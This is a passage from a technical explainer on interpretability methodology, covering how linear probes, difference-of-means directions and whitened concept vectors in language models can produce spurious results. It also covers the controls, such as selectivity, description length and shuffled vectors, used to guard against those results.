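In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often such a split exists. Take N points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which can be done in 2ᴺ ways. A labelling is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. (A hyperplane is a line in the plane, a flat sheet in three dimensions, and so on.) The points are in general position if no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Cover's function-counting theorem gives the number of separable labellings for any such set of points:

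C(N, d) = 2 Σₖ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d

The number doesn't depend on where the points are, and the proof shows why. Suppose we add one more point. Every labelling that was separable before is still separable with at least one choice of label for the new point. Both choices work if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a fixed point costs it one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings for which this is possible is the same as for N points in d − 1 dimensions. Therefore

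C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and the formula follows by starting from a single point, which has two labellings. In the plane, all 8 labellings of three points are separable, and 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label.

Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. With N ≤ d + 1 there are at most d tosses, so the probability is 1 and every labelling is separable. With N = 2(d + 1) there are 2d + 1 tosses, and "at most d heads" means fewer heads than tails, which has a probability of exactly one half. For d = 4,096 the change from nearly all to nearly none is abrupt:

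| Examples | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

These are ordinary sizes for a probing experiment. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses linear probes on 4,096-dimensional activations from the language model Qwen3.5-9B. Each probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters, one per dimension plus a constant, so it could fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. The paper's alternative probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, has 1,049,089 parameters.

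Activations are usually in general position, because small variations between inputs are enough to ensure it. The main exception is a network's embedding layer. Unless the network adds information about position there, every occurrence of a token has the same vector, so no probe can give two occurrences different labels. The theorem guarantees only that a separating hyperplane exists. The points may lie extremely close to it, and a probe with a penalty on large weights might then not find it.

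### Random groups 13 standard deviations apart

Even a direction computed without training can separate random groups. Researchers often define a concept's direction as the average activation for inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it. If we draw 100 points from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and split them at random into two groups of 50, the difference between the two group averages can separate the groups in the same way.

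Each coordinate of a group's average has variance 1/50, so each coordinate of the difference between the two averages has variance 1/25. The length of the difference is therefore about √(4096/25) = 12.8. If we project the points onto the direction of this difference, the spread within each group is about 1, so the two averages are nearly 13 standard deviations apart. A histogram of the projected points would show two narrow peaks with a wide gap between them.

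The gap exists because every point helped to determine the direction. A point's inner product with its own group's average includes its squared length divided by 50, which is about 82, while its inner product with the other group's average has no such term. After division by 12.8, this term moves each point 6.4 towards its own side. New points weren't part of either average, so the projections of both groups are centred on zero and the direction classifies them no better than chance.

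With n points in each group, the gap is about √(2d/n) standard deviations:

| Points per group | Gap on the same points | Accuracy on the same points | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 12.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 500 | 4.0 | 98% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 74% | 50% |

The last row has 10,000 points, too many for a hyperplane to separate perfectly when the labels are random. The direction still correctly classifies 74% of the points it was fitted to, so an imperfect split is not evidence that a result is genuine.

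Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the gap smaller. In the formula, d becomes the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. If this number is 100, two random groups of 50 are about 2 standard deviations apart, which could still be mistaken for a real difference.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed such directions from 15 prompts with worked examples of a task and 15 without. The models included two of width 4,096. A plot of the 30 activations along the direction would be worthless as evidence, because random groups of that size could look just as well separated. Nadaf's evidence was that adding the direction to the model's activations made it perform the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, this also worked on prompts worded differently from those used to compute the direction, and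 accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points for the best tasks.

The result in Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, is easier to misread. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. For each question, they then built a direction from the activations that produced the correct answer and those that didn't. Rotating the second run's activation onto this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85%.

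But building the direction for a question requires knowing its correct answer, so the 85% doesn't measure accuracy on unseen questions. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average. They conclude that a helpful direction exists for most questions, and leave predicting it to future work.

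### As many dimensions as examples

A probe that predicts a number instead of a class can also generally fit any numbers exactly if it has as many adjustable weights as examples. Karkada and colleagues measured how this affects predictions on new examples, using the word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 from their Wikipedia experiments. They projected the vectors onto the first r principal components, trained a linear probe on 60 randomly chosen words to predict the year, with no penalty on large weights, and tested it on 60 others. They repeated this 100 times for each r.

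The training error fell as r increased. Since the components are approximately sinusoids, the probe can combine them to approximate a straight line, and each higher frequency improves the approximation. In their theory, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r. A linear probe can therefore recover years accurately even though the years lie on a curve, so its success doesn't show that the model represents time as a straight line.

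At r = 60, where the number of dimensions equalled the number of training words, the training error fell to zero and the test error peaked. With fewer dimensions, the probe fits the examples only approximately, which averages out some of their peculiarities. With exactly 60, only one set of weights fits all the examples, and those weights are often huge because they must also reproduce every small irregularity. With more than 60, many sets of weights fit perfectly and the method selects the smallest, so the test error falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent.

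An idealised case shows how sharp the peak can be. If the n training inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all r directions, random noise in the labels adds its own variance to the expected squared test error, multiplied by

r/(n − r − 1) if r < n − 1, or n/(r − n − 1) if r > n + 1

With n = 60, this factor is about 1 at r = 30, 14 at r = 55, 15 at r = 65 and 1 again at r = 120.

Excess capacity can make a probe miss real information as well as appear to find information that isn't there. For example, an unpenalised regression trained on about 4,000 activations of width 4,096 is close to the peak in test error. It would fit its training data almost perfectly but do badly on new data, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the activations contain no information about the variable. Karkada and colleagues got better test results by adding a penalty on large weights.

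### What survives testing on new data

Testing a probe on held-out examples removes the effects of Cover's theorem and of the difference of means. If the labels are random and the examples independent, the expected accuracy on held-out examples is 50%, however many dimensions the probe has. But a probe can be accurate on held-out examples without detecting the property the researcher had in mind.

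One reason is that the same words occur in both the training and the test data. If "table" is nearly always a noun, a probe can learn to recognise "table" and give the right answer in nearly every new sentence. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured this effect in a harder task. They trained probes to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from Pythia-410M's activations just before the verb. The probes reached 93% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. But looking up the last word before the verb in a table of training examples gave 84.7%. Only the remaining eight points or so are evidence that the activations carry information from earlier in the sentence.

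Related examples cause a similar problem. Two activations from one piece of reasoning are strongly correlated, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe can succeed by recognising the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this in a separate experiment, where they trained probes to distinguish activations that led to the right answer from those that didn't. They divided the data by question, so that no probe was tested on reasoning it had been trained on. (A score of 0.5 would be chance on their measure, the area under the ROC curve, and the probes averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.)

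Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, needed a stricter split between training and test data. They probed for judgements about responsibility, such as whether a person in a story had acted intentionally. They had generated many of the stories from 11 templates, and two stories from one template can have different names and details but the same plot. The researchers therefore grouped these stories into eight types of scenario and tested each probe on a type absent from its training data. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, so that a story and its translation wouldn't end up with one in the training data and the other in the test data.

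Choosing the best of many layers can also produce a good score by chance. With 100 test examples, the accuracy of a probe that only guesses has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If we test one such probe at each of 32 layers and the results are independent, the best will average about 60%. A score of 60% from a single probe would be significant at the usual threshold. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but not zero. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring the accuracy on another.

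### Control tasks and selectivity

Probing became popular in the second half of the 2010s. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, work from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. It was less clear how much of this success came from the activations and how much from the probes. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training each probe a second time on labels unrelated to language.

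The part-of-speech control task in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" randomly gives each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it keeps in every sentence. "Table" might always be an adverb and "ran" always a number. The tags are meaningless, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences by memorising which word has which tag. Shuffling the labels of individual examples wouldn't reveal this memorisation, because "table" could have a different tag each time.

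A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using a standard collection of newspaper text. They also probed for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The control for this task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

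| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

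The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but more than 20 points better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a lot. It can't store a separate tag for every word in a large vocabulary, but a modest number of common words make up much of any text.

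Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to reconsider a comparison between ELMo's two layers. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggested that this layer represented parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may arise because it is closer to the input, which probably makes individual words easier to recognise. Probes on an untrained version of the network reached 96.3% accuracy, but their selectivity was only 20.6.

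### Probes that memorise, and controls that mislead

Nadaf trained 1,272 probes, each a network with 1,024 hidden units, on activations from six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes had to predict the answers to simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour. Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. On their training data, 591 probes were correct at least 95% of the time. On test data, 426 of these were correct less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 were correct at least half the time.

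Nadaf presents this collapse as the kind of problem that control tasks were designed to detect, but the test data alone revealed it. The control was more useful for the colour task, where test accuracy alone would have suggested success. The probes scored between 82% and 88% on test data in all six models, but between 88% and 99% on control labels. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that ignores the activation can include nearly all of them in its ten guesses.

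Nadaf concludes that no decoder could recover information about an object's colour from the activations. The result doesn't support this, because a test that almost any probe can pass can't show whether the information is there. Nadaf's other measurements suggest that it is, at least in some models. The logit lens applies a model's own output layer to an earlier activation, so it needs no training. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, it ranked the correct colour in the top ten 73% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A better test would have scored only the probe's first guess and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common colour.

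Small differences in these results could also be sampling error. Nadaf reports the best layer for each task, with 80 to 150 test examples, and accepts a result if selectivity is at least 0.05. At that sample size, a difference of 0.05 is within sampling error, even before accounting for the choice of the best layer. The largest values, such as 0.77 for naming a thing's category in the instruction-tuned Gemma, are far larger than sampling error would explain.

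Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity in a larger study, which probed two sizes of Pythia for 12 properties at 19 points in training. For dependency length (how far a word is from the one it depends on) and dependency depth (how many links separate it from the root of the sentence), selectivity was negative at every point in both models. The control task was easier than the real one because its labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe can easily read from the residual stream, while the real labels depended on the rest of the sentence.

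Selectivity for both properties stayed below zero, but it rose steadily during training while the control scores hardly changed. This is evidence that the properties became easier to read, so negative selectivity doesn't show that the models lacked them. Wang and colleagues still advise interpreting such cases conservatively.

The controls had the opposite problem in five other tasks, which concerned how often single tokens and sequences of two or three tokens occur. No token or sequence appeared in both the training and the test data, so memorising was useless and the control probes did worse than always predicting the average, with a negative R². Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the characters in words, argues that control tasks don't apply if the training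 and test data have no words in common. This is right about memorising words, but a probe could still use other shortcuts. Long words tend to be rarer, for example, so it might partly rely on how common a word is.

Even an applicable control may be too weak. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for a pattern in activations that marks memorised text, including text the probe hadn't been trained on. With shuffled labels, probe accuracy was about 50%. A second control, which measured how well a probe could tell texts apart for reasons other than memorisation, reached about 70% in GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral 7B. The real probes beat both controls, exceeding the second by an average of 19 points in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral. With only the shuffled labels for comparison, the paper would have mistaken a good part of an unrelated difference between the texts for memorisation.

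### Whether memorising is a fault

The most thorough criticism of selectivity came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much an activation R reduces the uncertainty about a label T. If H(T) is the uncertainty without the activation and H_q(T | R) is the average loss of a probe q on new data, both in bits, then

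I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information the activations contain about the structure, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is. It also follows that "the activations encode the structure" and "the probe has merely learned the task" are not competing explanations, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the activations.

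Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. The control labels also don't resemble real ones, because a word always has the same tag in a control task, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

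"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes comparing activations with a simpler representation of the same words. The gain is the information about the label in the activations minus the information in fixed word vectors, which ignore the sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and a probe on fixed vectors to 0.39, so the sentence contributed 0.16 bits. BERT did better than the fixed vectors in five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. These comparisons are more informative than selectivity because they directly measure how much of a probe's success depends on context.

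*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem with selectivity. Its probe is a prompt that makes a language model output the labels. The probe reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task for parts of speech, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best at measuring the model rather than learning the task. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe alone. But the labels are tied to words, which the activations encode.

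The argument from mutual information also has a serious weakness, which Pimentel and colleagues recognise. If every sentence leads to different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, but so does an encrypted copy of the sentence. A perfect probe would give the same result for every layer of every such network, so it would measure a property of the language rather than the network. A useful representation differs from an encrypted one in how easily the rest of the network can extract the information, and measuring this requires some limit on the probe.

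### Description length and smaller probes

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) builds the limit into the measurement. Suppose that two people both have the activations, and one wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. They can train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. The total cost is

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where p comes from a probe trained only on earlier batches

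If the probe learns the task from a few examples, the remaining labels take few bits to send, so the total number of bits is lower than for a probe that needs thousands of examples, even if both reach the same final accuracy.

Description length distinguishes memorising from learning a rule, and measuring it doesn't require a control task. If 45 equally likely tags are assigned to words at random, the first occurrence of each word takes at least about 5.5 bits on average to encode, because nothing in the activations predicts its tag. With real tags, a probe can often infer a new word's tag from similar words. The paper used a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and argues that this measure removes the need to search for settings that make a probe selective. But a shortcut that is easy to learn also has a short description, so researchers still need to compare the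 result with a simple baseline, such as fixed word vectors.

A simpler approach is to restrict the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing a network from 1,000 hidden units to 10, or training on 10% or 1% of the sentences, was effective for parts of speech. A penalty on large weights worked better for dependency edges. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular method at the time, didn't reliably help and sometimes reduced selectivity.

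Another option is to project the activations onto a few principal components. With 50 components, a linear probe can fit every labelling of at most 51 examples in general position, compared with 4,097 at full width. This works only if the components are chosen without using the labels, and it discards any property with little variance, such as the phonetic information in the top layers of the speech model described earlier. Smaller probes can also miss information that isn't linear. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the best bilinear probe for dependency edges reached 91.0% accuracy, while a network with two hidden layers reached 94.7% but had a selectivity of only 1.3. They suggest that the simpler probe misses some information about sentence structure, in which case insisting on high selectivity would hide it.

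## Orthogonal concepts and simplices that random words also form

A direction fitted to two random groups of points can separate them because those same points determined it. Similarly, when researchers compute a vector for each of many concepts and measure the angles between the vectors, invented concepts can show the geometry that a theory predicts for real ones if there are enough dimensions.

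*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory about the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a final activation λ. Each token y has a fixed output vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The paper reports that the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B encode hierarchies of meaning as right angles, and that categories such as kinds of animal form simplices.

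### Concepts as vectors

A model's predictions don't fix the angles between its output vectors. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, the inner products λ·γ(y) stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the angles change. Anyone who wants to interpret the angles therefore has to choose A. Park and colleagues wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, to be at right angles. They estimated the necessary transformation by whitening:

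g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − average of γ)

Across the vocabulary, the whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions.

Each concept has a set of tokens. The set for animal, for example, includes "dog" and "trout". Mammal is subordinate to animal because every token in its set is also in the set for animal. A vector ℓ(animal) represents the concept if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more likely without affecting subordinate or independent concepts. For example, it must not change the odds of "dog" against "trout".

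Adding ℓ changes the log odds of two tokens by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). For two animals this change must be zero, so all animal words have the same inner product with ℓ(animal). All other words must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. With the right length for ℓ(animal), we then have

ℓ(animal)·g(y) = ‖ℓ(animal)‖² if y is an animal, and 0 if not

The main theorem follows from the same requirement. If vectors of this kind exist, then

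ℓ(animal)·[ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)] = 0

ℓ(animal)·[ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(bird)] = 0

By the same theorem, the difference between animal and plant is perpendicular to the difference between mammal and bird, and successive steps down a hierarchy are perpendicular to one another. By a separate proposition, if a model can freely set the probabilities of several mutually exclusive categories, their vectors are the corners of a simplex.

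Park and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which its words had a large average and a small variance. In the whitened space, this vector is similar to the average of the words' vectors, so the calculations below use the average.

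The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, and Llama 3 8B gave similar results. Without whitening, the cosines were no longer close to 0. In a plot of Gemma's vocabulary, the words for mammals, birds and fish gathered around the corners of a triangle.

### The same pictures from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on concepts that should not fit the theory. Joy and sadness appeared to have the same right angles as animals and mammals. Five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, also appeared to have these right angles, and they formed simplices. The animal words kept their geometry after the researchers replaced Gemma's output matrix with an untrained, random one.

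To explain this, Golechha and colleagues imagined a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Suppose that whitening makes the six output vectors exactly orthogonal, each with length 1. We can now invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes", and in which a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". The vectors that meet the definition are

ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ(lant) = a, ℓ(nant) = b

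The inner product of ℓ(blegg) with a is 1/3, and its squared length is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, so

ℓ(blegg)·[ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)] = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

ℓ(blegg)·[ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)] = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

Every other hierarchy of the six letters also satisfies the theorem. The average of a set of m orthogonal unit vectors has a squared length of 1/m, and its inner product with the average of any subset is 1/m too. (Golechha and colleagues used the sum a + b + c instead of the average. The first relation then fails, because the result is 1 − 3 = −2, but the average repairs their example.)

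Whitening also subtracts the mean, so the six vectors can't be exactly orthogonal. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) define whitening so that the points have a variance of 1 in every direction in which they vary. If there are enough dimensions, the Gram matrix of n whitened points is therefore (n − 1)(I − 11ᵀ/n), where 1 is a column of ones, whatever the original data were. For six points, every cosine is −1/5, so they form a regular simplex in five dimensions. The theorem still holds exactly, because centring subtracts the same vector from every concept, and that vector is orthogonal to every difference between concepts. In such a model, whitening would erase any effect of training on the angles.

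Gemma has 2,048 dimensions and 125 times as many tokens, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. However, it does make both the mean squared inner product over all pairs and the mean squared length equal to the number of dimensions. If the vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine is therefore 1/√2048, or about 0.022, exactly as for random vectors and regardless of what the model has learned.

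Whitening fixes a word's average squared cosine with the vocabulary, but the word can still have larger cosines with related words. If it had a cosine of 0.1 with each of 300 related words, they would contribute only about 2% of the sum of its squared cosines with the whole vocabulary. Whitening therefore explains why unrelated words are nearly orthogonal, but it doesn't imply that animal words have nothing in common.

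The plots have another problem, unrelated to whitening. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for their plots from the same words they then displayed, so nonsense words will also gather around the corners of their own triangle, as the random groups did in the previous section.

### Why a simplex is no evidence

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In general, any k + 1 points form a simplex unless they fit into fewer than k dimensions. Only an exact coincidence could keep the vectors for mammal, bird and fish from forming a triangle, so we learn nothing about Gemma by finding one.

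The proposition about simplices doesn't help, because it shows only that a model that can freely set the probabilities of mammals, birds and fish must have a simplex, not that a model with a simplex has that freedom. Even a regular simplex would not be evidence, since random high-dimensional vectors of similar length are nearly equidistant. An irregular simplex could be more informative, because chance would be unlikely to put the mammal vector much closer to the bird vector than to the fish vector.

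Park replied online that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a length, and that the polytopes follow naturally from this. The theory predicts that the words in each category cluster at its corner, though Park acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed. This prediction is a stronger test of the theory than the simplex, but testing it requires words that weren't used to locate the corners.

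Park also showed that the critics' example of joy and sadness was wrong because their plot left out the vector for joy. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, so the two were far from orthogonal. The cosine between the two emotions was 0.22, about ten times the chance level of 0.022, so they are more alike than random concepts. This is plausible because a text about feelings can make both "sad" and "happy" more likely.

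### The shuffled-vector control

Park accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the final version of the paper has several. In the most important control, the researchers shuffled Gemma's output vectors among the tokens and repeated the analysis. After the shuffle, the mammal words are still a subset of the animal words, but their vectors come from arbitrary tokens.

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
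|---|---|---|
| Projection of unseen words onto their concept's vector (the theory predicts 1) | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Cosine between concepts with the same parent | Clearly positive | Close to 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child − parent, using all words | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate 70% sample of words for each concept | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

The third row confirms the critics' main point. Shuffled vectors have the predicted right angles because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. An appendix to the paper derives this in much the same way as the six-letter example.

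The fourth row gives the paper's defence. Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The right angles remained in the real vectors but not in the shuffled ones. Since −0.2 is far outside the range expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions, they concluded that the right angles reflect meaning.

But the sampling itself can produce the −0.2. Suppose that all word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, that the parent has k times as many words as the child, and that each sample keeps a share p of its concept's words. The expected cosine is then about

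−(1 − p)/√(k + 1 − 2p)

With p = 0.7, the cosine is −0.24 if the parent is twice as large as the child, −0.19 if three times as large and −0.10 if ten times as large. It is negative because 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, so these words no longer make the child's average resemble the parent's.

Real vectors avoid this effect if a concept's words have something in common. The average of a real category contains a part that all its words share and a remainder that comes from their individual differences. Missing words affect only the remainder, which shrinks as the number of words grows. If 500 animal words have a typical cosine of 0.1 between them and the "child" is an arbitrary half of them, the expected cosine in the 70% test is −0.04 instead of −0.24. An invented subtype of a real category would therefore pass. The control is good evidence that animal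 words resemble one another, but not that the model represents the hierarchy below them as right angles.

The real cosines also centre on zero for an arithmetical reason. If the subtypes divide all the parent's words between them, and each vector is an average, the differences between child and parent, weighted by subtype size, add up to exactly zero. Some children can then have a positive cosine only if others have a negative one. The spread of the cosines still has some meaning, because a small spread implies that no subtype is much more "animal" than the others. But this is a weaker claim than that hierarchy is encoded as orthogonality.

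Another baseline in the paper replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine is then far from 0, and Park and colleagues took this to rule out high dimension as the explanation. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that the contrast is largely trivial. The random parent is in both vectors that the test compares, so its squared length remains in their dot product even if it is unrelated to the child. If the parent and child are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine is −0.71.

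### Interventions without running the model

The theory is about the effect of adding a concept vector to the model's final activation, so Park and colleagues also calculated this effect for three pairs of concepts.

| Direction added | Change in log odds between the two parents | Contrast inside the second parent | Change in its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
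| Fluid to solid | 9.8 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

Each change is the inner product of the added direction and the difference between two output vectors, so it doesn't depend on the text. Again, the researchers measured it on the words they had used to estimate the direction. Two random sets of 50 words would give a change of about √(2 × 2048/50) = 9.1 between the sets, and almost none on average between subsets of the same set. The general pattern in the table is therefore not evidence for the theory.

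The changes for individual pairs of words in the last column also vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.5. The difference between two random whitened vectors has a standard deviation of about 1.4 along any direction, so the words inside a category are hardly more uniform than random ones.

The 14.4 means that the scientist and contestant words differ by more than chance, unless their vectors are unusually long. Every concept had at least 50 words, and larger random sets would give changes smaller than 9.1.

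### A real hierarchy from word counts

The positive cosines between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird, are much harder to dismiss than the right angles. Shuffled siblings have no words in common and are nearly orthogonal, so the similarity between real siblings must come from the model's output vectors. Whether the model needs a special mechanism to produce this similarity remains open.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that hierarchical geometry can arise from how often words occur together. They start from the same matrix of word counts that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months, but replace distance in the calendar with the number of links between two words in WordNet. In Wikipedia text, the measure of how often two words occur together falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each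 link. If similarity depends only on this distance, the principal components split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

Gemma's output vectors followed this pattern in many trees of 15 words. They matched the predicted components better than they did after Nava and Wyart shuffled the vectors within each tree, a strict control that changes only the vectors' places in the tree. The match didn't depend on whitening. It also appeared in the middle layers of Gemma and a Llama model, though much more weakly.

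They then repeated Park and colleagues' parent–child test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The cosines were again close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. Gemma's hierarchy is therefore real, but word counts are enough to produce the near-right angles, so the angles are not evidence that the model keeps each level separate in order to control it separately.

### What whitening removes

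If related concepts are naturally at an angle other than 90°, forcing them towards independence may discard information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared Gemma 3's input vectors for 301 words with people's ratings of those words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and whitening reduced them by about 20% on average.

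They also moved words along one scale and measured how the model's associations changed on the others. For instance, moving "winter" towards beautiful made the model more likely to call it kind. The side effects were proportional to the cosines between the scales, so those angles carry some information about how the model behaves.

Whitening has advantages too. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found coherent features in a whitened output matrix but none in the original one. Whether to whiten seems to depend on the purpose. The claim about orthogonality still has a serious weakness, because the right angles appear only after a transformation designed to remove correlations.

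### Size instead of shape

The critics' lists of nonsense words came from ChatGPT and might not have been random enough, so one reader repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These sets also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animals. The reader checked this informally and published no numbers, but there is good reason to expect the difference.

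The average of N unrelated whitened vectors has a length of about √(2048/N), which is 4.5 for 100 words. If the words have an average cosine of r with one another, the length becomes

√(2048 · [1/N + r(1 − 1/N)])

With r = 0.05, the average of 100 words has a length of 11.0. A similarity between words that is barely noticeable in any one pair can therefore more than double the size of the simplex, while its shape may stay the same.

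The length of a category's average vector is only meaningful in comparison with random sets of the same number of words, because small sets have long averages by chance. A better measure is the inner product of the averages of two halves of the category, which removes the 1/N term. For 100 words with r = 0.05, its expected value is 2048 × 0.05 = 102. For 100 unrelated words, it is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Park and colleagues' first control, which projects unseen words, is a test of this kind and the strongest evidence in their paper.

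The length of a whitened vector can also be large for reasons unrelated to its category. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, studied encoders that turn images and captions into vectors. Whitening reduced the leading directions' share of the squared length from 66–69% to 9–27%. Most of the length then came from directions in which the original vectors had hardly varied, and the length measured how atypical an input was. If the same is true of a language model's output vectors, a category of unusual words could have a large simplex even if its words were unrelated. The comparison between two halves is less vulnerable to this problem, because unrelated vectors cancel out however long they are. But rare words may also resemble one another because they are rare, so the random sets should match the category in word frequency as well as in number of words.

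## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in transformer activations

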